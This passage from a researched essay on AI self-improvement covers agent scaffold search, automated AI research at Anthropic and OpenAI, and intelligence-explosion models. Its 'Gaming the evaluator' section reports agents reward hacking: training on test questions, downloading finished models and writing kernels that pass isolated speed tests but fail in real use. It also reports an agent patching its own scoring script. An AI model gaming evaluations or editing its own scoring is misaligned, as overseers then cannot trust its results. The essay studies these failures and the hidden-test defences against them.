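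|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both new agents clearly beat the starting agent. Their lead over the human-built agent is less consistent. It is large on ALE-Bench, but even the stripped-down starting agent did slightly better than the human-built one there. On FML-Bench the difference is well within the margin of error, and on MLE-Bench only the round-47 agent has a convincing lead. The weather result is only one task, but it is striking because none of the tasks in the search involved physics. Both new agents found nearly the same improvement to a forecasting program in all three attempts, while each of the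 older agents found something comparable at most once.

Two changes account for much of the difference between the first agent and the final one. One was to send the language model a short summary at every step instead of the agent's entire history. By the end of a run, this made the prompts 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, which left more of the budget for experiments.

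The other change was to the search. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far, and could get stuck. The new one divides its efforts among five strategies, among them cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, mostly using a rule called UCB1. In its standard form, UCB1 picks the strategy with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of steps so far and n is how many of them used that strategy. After 50 steps, a strategy with an average of 0.70 over 40 tries would get 0.70 + 0.44 = 1.14, and one with an average of 0.50 over 5 tries would get 0.50 + 1.25 = 1.75, so the agent would try the second. Every five steps, it also takes its best solution and continues from it with a different strategy. UCB1 dates from 2002, and the formula that guides AlphaGo's tree search belongs to the same family. Weco's team had not built anything like this search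 policy into its own agent, according to Noqta, so the idea was new to its designers even though its main ingredient was old.

A better scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash with the new scaffold scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 with the original scaffold scored 1,796. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

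The final code is also hard to understand. Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which parts produce the gains and which are leftovers from earlier rounds. One new rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but when they replayed it on the outside benchmarks, it had never changed a choice.

People chose the tasks, the budgets, the grading method and the rule for keeping rewrites. They did not change the weights of either language model, and they kept the outer agent the same for the whole run. So AIDE², unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, improved one agent without changing the agent that made the improvements.

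### Changing the weights

Scaffold changes don't alter the language model itself. SEAL (from "self-adapting language models"), a 2025 system, does alter it, by having the model write its own training material. For example, the model might write out the implications of a passage of text. The system trains a copy of the model on this material and tests whether the copy answers questions better. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for writing material that improved the copy's answers.

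SEAL is closer to self-improvement than AIDE² in one respect, because the model that writes the training material is also the model that changes. As it gets better at writing this material, it can learn more from later texts. But people choose the texts, the questions and the outer learning rule that teaches the model to write better material, and SEAL cannot replace that rule with a better one. Training on new material can also damage what a network learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so a long series of updates may undo some of the gains.

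A later system, SIA, changes both weights and scaffold. According to *SIA* (2026), an article in An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, the system's developers at Hexo Labs and the University of Oxford report that combining the two kinds of change achieves gains that neither achieves alone. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b does the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as the "meta-agent" and supplies feedback. As in AIDE², a stronger outside model helps improve a weaker one, which means that much of the skill at improving was there from the start.

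### Gaming the evaluator

All of these loops keep whatever scores well, which is a problem when a high score does not mean a good result. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the same online book, describes blatant cases in PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark, where agents trained on the test questions or downloaded finished models instead of doing the training.

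The usual defence is a hidden test. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies this approach across thousands of attempts by three frontier models to speed up GPU kernels and other algorithms. The agents could see a proxy score that took little compute to calculate, while the researchers also had realistic tasks that the agents could not see. If the proxy score rises while the score on the hidden tasks stays flat or falls, the agent has probably exploited the proxy.

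In AIDE², about a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed had beaten the best agent on the public score, so a system that relied on public scores would have accepted them. Not all of these involved cheating, since an agent can fit its solution too closely to the visible data without doing anything improper.

Weco also tested the agents for reward hacking on writing GPU kernels, a kind of task that was not part of the search. The agents tried to make each kernel fast in an isolated speed test, and the researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real neural networks. They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 2 per cent faster in isolation but crashed in the real program or kept less than half of its speed advantage. The hacking rate was 55 per cent for the starting agent, 39 per cent for the round-47 agent, 32 per cent for the round-85 agent and 39 per cent for the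 human-built agent.

The decline in reward hacking is encouraging because nobody had told the system to reduce it. But there were only 38 cases per agent, and the final agent's lead over the human-built one was about three cases. The definition of reward hacking also includes kernels that just happened to work badly in a larger program. Selection on private scores may have favoured agents whose solutions also worked elsewhere, and one of the rewrites added a standing reminder that hidden data would decide the final score. Srikanth and colleagues could not establish which changes caused the decline.

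In another episode, the private scoring script for one task had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a solution failed just one. The outer agent noticed this and added a small patch to the inner agent that stopped the crashes. Srikanth and colleagues point out that it repaired the evaluation when it could have exploited it. The episode is still worrying, because an agent that can repair its own scoring could also corrupt it. The patch may also account for part of the rise in the grade, since stopping the crashes would raise the grade even if the agent's research had not improved. It cannot explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

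The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a possible leak, because the instructions to o1 included SWE-bench's official tests, which the coding agents were not supposed to see. In principle, o1 could have passed on the answers, but Zhang and colleagues read through logs and code changes and found no sign that it had. The good results on Polyglot support this finding, since answers to SWE-bench tasks would not have helped there.

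Even an evaluator that no agent can cheat may stop being useful, because once every new version passes the same tests, the scores no longer show which is best. According to the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), self-improving systems tend to get better for a while and then level off at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well people measure improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) presents a method from researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs that is meant to get past this limit. The difficulty is greatest where there is no automatic test. The researcher Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that if an AI system can't tell whether its own work is good, the self-improvement loop may stop after one round.

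### Whether later rounds go faster

Srikanth and colleagues call AIDE² recursive self-improvement because each rewrite that the system keeps becomes the starting point for the next. This is a weak definition. A stronger one also requires the improvements to make the system better at producing further improvements. Self-improvement in this stronger sense is the kind that could lead to accelerating progress.

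Weco tested the stronger claim in what it calls the ignition test. The researchers gave the agent from round 47 the outer agent's job of rewriting a copy of itself. For comparison, the human-built agent rewrote the same copy. Each did this three times, for 50 rounds. The average final grades were almost identical, 0.780 for the round-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The round-47 agent got close to its final level in about 20 rounds and the human-built agent took about 40, so the round-47 agent may have been faster at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the results varied widely between runs.

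A clear answer would take a lot of computing time. At the pace of the main run, 50 rounds take about four days, so the six runs took roughly 24 days of running time, and every round involved testing an agent on the full set of tasks. Chance affects both what the outer agent proposes and how well each proposal scores, so detecting small differences takes many repeats.

Newer systems can also edit the part of themselves that makes the edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two, Gödel Agent and HyperAgents. HyperAgents extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks outside coding, such as reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Its developers report that it got better both at its tasks and at improving itself, and that the gains carried over to tasks it had not trained on. These results and the Darwin Gödel Machine's lead over the version with a fixed modifier make it likely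 that one round of improvement can help the next.

Acceleration requires more than that. The easiest improvements usually come first, so even a better improver may slow down as the problems get harder, as AIDE² appears to have done after its first six rounds. A 2026 survey of the field concluded that nobody had yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement, and the ignition test does not change that conclusion. Noqta quotes Weco as saying that "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

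## How much AI research do AI systems now do, and what do people still supply?

AlphaEvolve and the agents that edit their own code work on problems that people have set up. AI companies now also use agents in the everyday research behind their next models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on this. Agents write much of the code and run many of the experiments. They can also propose experiments, at least when someone has given them a problem and a way to score the results. People still set most of the direction, which includes choosing the problems and deciding which results to trust.

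### Carrying out experiments

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

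Anthropic measures one kind of research work more directly with a test it repeats for every new model. The model receives code for training a small AI model and tries to speed it up as much as it can, but the faster version must still pass the original tests. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

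Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that a company already uses to train its largest models presumably leaves much less. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent. The human figure also doesn't show the best a person could do, since Anthropic gives no result for someone with a week or a month. The comparison between the two Claude models is more informative because both started from the same code.

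OpenAI has published figures on how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had itself set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and announced the result.

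By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A day of agent work counts the same whether the agent succeeds or fails.

OpenAI updated its success rates for coding agents in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the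 code that runs finished models for users.

In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Researchers choose what to delegate, so a 46 per cent success rate does not mean that agents could do 46 per cent of all research. The rates may also understate how much agents have improved, if researchers give them harder tasks as they get better. Over the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

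On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic's rates are higher, but the two sets of figures are not comparable because another Claude judged Anthropic's sessions and the companies define their tasks differently.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. Claude had to decide what to test, but the problem was obvious, and so was how to tell whether it had been fixed.

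### Proposing experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents built on Claude designed all the experiments. The agents worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day face the same problem in supervising AI systems more capable than they are.

The project had a clear scale for success. The floor was how well the weak supervisor would do on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when it trained on correct answers. Researchers can then score a method by how much of the gap it closes:

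gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, closed 97 per cent. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, for instance, the researchers' result would be 64.6 and the agents' 79.4.

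The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. That makes the comparison a weaker measure of skill, but a laboratory may not care, since it can run many agents at once and $18,000 is not much for a research project.

A bigger reservation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the 97 per cent measures success on the test rather than progress on the original problem. The agents may have found methods that suited their particular models and test, as the code-rewriting agents sometimes did with their evaluators. Methods that people develop on small models often fail on large ones too.

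People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic describes setting the direction as "the only meaningful role a human played". Within that problem, the agents had much more freedom than DiscoRL's meta-network, whose designers had fixed the form of the rule. The project is unusual. One Anthropic employee said that normally "humans have ideas", which models then implement, test and evaluate about ten times faster than before.

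### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can steer an investigation. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude took a direction that temporarily set the session back. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It rated the model's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

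Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this result does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. To check whether the judge was biased towards AI, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 other moments, in which the person's next step had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time in those cases.

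The two results can be combined. If a fraction *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, Mythos Preview's suggestions would win

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of the time. This is more than half only if *d* is above 0.68, so the model would have the better suggestion on average only for a researcher who went wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The calculation treats all decisions as equally important, though, and avoiding a long detour may be worth several slightly weaker steps.

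The rise from 51 to 64 per cent suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, and it is better evidence than either figure alone because both models faced the same moments. But these were decisions such as what to check next when a training run keeps crashing, which are much smaller than deciding what a team should work on for a year.

OpenAI has some evidence about the larger decisions. It sorted its agents' work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This measure probably understates their influence on planning, because a decision that commits a team for months may take only a paragraph to write. But OpenAI also says that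 people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. In November it said that "humans are still central to AI development", as quoted by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

### How much faster research has become

If agents do so much of the work, research should be going faster, but the speedup is hard to measure. The simplest method is to ask the researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, or else to say that the survey was not very meaningful.

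There are good reasons for such doubts. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, ran its own survey of people who use AI at work. They reported a median speedup of 3 times, but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a review that May, METR also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

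Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out the gain from the eightfold increase in code instead. Kwa used standard economic models and assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. All the models implied that researchers' total output had more than doubled. A simple model of this kind is

research output = C^a × N^(1−a)

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work and *a* is the weight of coding in the total. If coding counts for half and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or 2.8 times the research. If coding counts for only a quarter, the result is 1.7.

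In a comment on Kwa's post, a reader considers what would happen if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. If other work had taken half of everyone's time, researchers with instant coding could at most have doubled their useful code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that either other work is not a strict bottleneck or much of the new code contributes little. Anthropic's account gives some support to the second possibility. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that would have taken a person an estimated four years, but nobody would otherwise have done this work. It was useful, but presumably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's usual work. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

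The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

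METR compared how quickly scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
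| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The main estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the result.

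METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, and AI supplied about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the rate would then be about 1.2 times the earlier one. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR thinks causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025.

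Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, but could not always describe that evidence clearly. The redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that it found none likely to stop further acceleration over the next year. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

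Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

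A serious alternative to the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is that it came from the switch to reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread that began in 2024, pointed out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were not good enough to explain the change. That speed-up is usually attributed to reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have had the same speed-up later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise attributed the acceleration it found on three of four measures to reasoning models.

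A new training method could raise the rate of progress once and leave it there, whereas AI assistance should keep raising it as the assistants improve. A year of noisy scores is too short to distinguish between these two explanations. METR saw internal data that could help, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

### A sudden fall in loss

Some newer evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In November, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. For N tokens (words or parts of words), this is

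loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures. Up to February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. In terms of probabilities, the typical chance given to the right token had been growing by about 2 per cent a year and was now growing by about 17 per cent.

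The data show that something changed, but not that AI caused it. In another LessWrong thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that publicly known events explain most of the jump. OpenAI had largely failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human research had accumulated and OpenAI released it all together, with a lot of unused computing power to apply it to. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks any other explanation should have to account for the jump better. That seems right, since the timing fits without any contribution from agents.

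The measure also covers only part of what makes a model useful. It leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of ability do not show the break seen in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output.

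### Does direction-setting matter most?

Anthropic anticipates the objection to its figures that the research people still do may be the part that matters most. An agent could run experiments extremely quickly and still make no progress without someone to choose good ones. Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas like the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude does well.

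The company also argues that agents could speed up research a great deal without ever developing good judgement. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much depends on the share of the work that people keep:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose agents do everything except direction-setting ten times faster. If direction-setting was 5 per cent of the work, research as a whole speeds up 6.9 times, but if it was half, research speeds up only 1.8 times. Anthropic assumes direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work. It has already seen work pile up at the slower steps. People could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and employees working with Claude came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue.

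However, the formula treats all experiments as equally valuable. If researchers already run their most promising experiments first, additional ones will be worth less. Experiments also need computing power, which OpenAI expects to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Choosing which experiments to run matters more than before when agents can propose a thousand but there is only enough computing power for fifty.

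AlphaGo's history suggests that Anthropic's division between rare breakthroughs and routine improvement is too simple. The new network design and learning rule mattered far more than the optimiser's routine tuning, but neither was as big an idea as the Transformer. Both combined published methods in new ways, and people had to see that the combinations were worth trying. Much important AI research may be of this intermediate kind, so it matters whether agents can learn to recognise promising combinations.

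Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods can produce that kind of judgement. It also suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. The progress on the 129 research sessions fits that view, though the decisions involved were much smaller. Anthropic's reply therefore gives good reason to expect faster research while people set the direction, but much less reason to expect progress to continue without them.

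Some critics thought that Anthropic's essay was partly promotion. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw in the essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". The analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest large investments in new AI companies had gone to those focused on self-improvement. Commercial interest is a reason to want independent checks, but it does not make the figures wrong. Anthropic also published several facts that count against its case, including the 20 per cent result.

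Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened yet. Today, Claude writes code that helps Anthropic train a different model, and Anthropic's staff decide what that model should be and whether it is good enough. It is more accurate to say that Anthropic uses Claude to improve its products than that Claude improves itself. Claude's help could still speed up progress by letting Anthropic build better assistants sooner.

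### Training ideas that came from AI

If an AI system invented a new way to train models and a company then used it in a major one, that would be clear evidence of what agents contribute, but well-documented cases are hard to find. Gemini's training used AlphaEvolve's kernel, which made an existing calculation faster but didn't change how Gemini learned. The agents in the supervision project invented training methods, but those did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

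Anthropic has described an important counterexample, the jump in its models' progress that came with Mythos Preview. The company interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind the jump, and they confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time, which were less capable than Anthropic's current ones. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the nature of the advances secret.

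Because of that secrecy, the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none exist. A company would want to hide a training method from competitors if it was good enough to adopt, whether a person or an AI system thought of it. METR's estimate doesn't settle the question either, because agents could account for 80 per cent of the acceleration just by carrying out people's ideas faster.

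## Is a system that proposes its own improvements a good warning sign?

Sandberg said he would worry when software starts proposing improvements to AI. Faster research is usually welcome, so there has to be a particular reason for this worry. One possible reason is that if each improved system is better at improving the next, progress could become too fast for people to manage. Another is that people could lose the understanding they need to find and correct faults.

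### Good's argument

The argument from speed goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

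The argument gives a reason to think the next machine would be better, but no way to tell how much better or how soon. If each gain led only to a smaller one, the process could die out, like a reaction in nuclear fuel below critical size, to use Turing's comparison. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists several critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who think arguments like Good's assume accelerating growth without enough support.

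Good's argument also starts from a much more capable machine than Sandberg's warning sign requires. Software can suggest an effective learning rule while being worse than people at most other things.

### A model of the feedback loop

To find out whether the gains would grow or shrink, researchers have borrowed a model from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it in an overview whose authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The model describes how fast software quality, A, grows:

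dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when labour increases, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research labour.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, which leads to r further doublings of efficiency. Each doubling takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before, so the doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

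Chan and colleagues take r to be about 1.39, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, and start from a recent estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. The other two columns below use the same β and starting point.

| Time in months | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Third doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
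| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 24 |
| All nine | 17 | 41 | 108 |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times better. They take about a year and a half with r at 1.39 and nine years with r at 0.7. By the end of the faster case, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the pattern in the first column continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects that to happen, and Chan and colleagues treat it as a point where the model breaks down.

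The value of 1.39 is an average based on Ho and Whitfill's (2025) Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, Ho and Whitfill compared growth in software efficiency with the number of published papers, a stand-in for research labour. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty was large, with a 90 per cent range of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and 0.38 to 2.71 for the least certain field. The number of papers is also a crude measure of research labour. Language models use residual connections, which came from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind them.

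The value of λ is also questionable. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the more usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. With λ at 1 and r still at 1.39, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

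The model also measures efficiency, so in its explosion AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of progress separately, with efficiency getting more research out of each computer and capability reducing the share of tasks that only people can do.

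AI systems could do the work of a very large number of researchers even without an explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that AI systems use about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, though this figure could be about ten times too high or too low. It assumes AI systems that are as good as human experts but cost no more to run than today's.

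Another limit is the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The equation treats progress as continuous, but an AI system can't help design its successor's successor until the successor exists. Ord illustrates this with a model published by Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. The speed becomes infinite only because the rounds shrink towards zero. If rounds have some minimum length, progress can still accelerate enormously, but only a limited number of rounds fit into any period.

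Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, while the ninth doubling in the table takes about two weeks. Companies could reduce the delay by improving a model after its main training or by rewriting its scaffold. More efficient algorithms would also shorten training. How much of the delay these methods could remove is unknown.

### Does computing power set a limit?

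AI researchers usually need computers to test their ideas, so a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computing time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes computing power for experiments, for running the AI researchers, and for training the resulting models, and a shortage of any of these could hold up progress. The calculation behind the table doesn't account for these limits.

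Epoch AI made this objection more precise with a standard formula for combining labour and equipment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that argues against the objection, writes it as

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, and α is the weight of computing power. The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the pace has a maximum no matter how much labour grows. With α at one half and computing power fixed at today's level, the maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace.

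| ρ | Maximum pace, relative to today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 102 |
| 0 | No maximum |

Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, taken from a study of American manufacturing. With that value, even unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most about six. Economists' estimates for other industries imply maximum speedups between about 2 and 100 times.

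Forethought has several reasons for thinking that AI research is less restricted. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to equipment typically varied only by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. The studies also count workers without measuring how clever they are or how fast they think. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same computers.

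A sceptic can answer that small experiments are not enough, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Forethought replies that the world can run fewer experiments at close to full size than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI computing power, yet this has not slowed the improvement of algorithms. It puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would allow a long acceleration before computing power became a serious obstacle. It tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an explosion despite this obstacle, meaning a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute, within a year and without new hardware.

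*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from AI companies instead of factories. It covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. It is above 1 when the inputs can easily replace each other and below 1 when more of one is of little use without more of the other. Epoch AI's manufacturing figure corresponds to a σ of 0.7.

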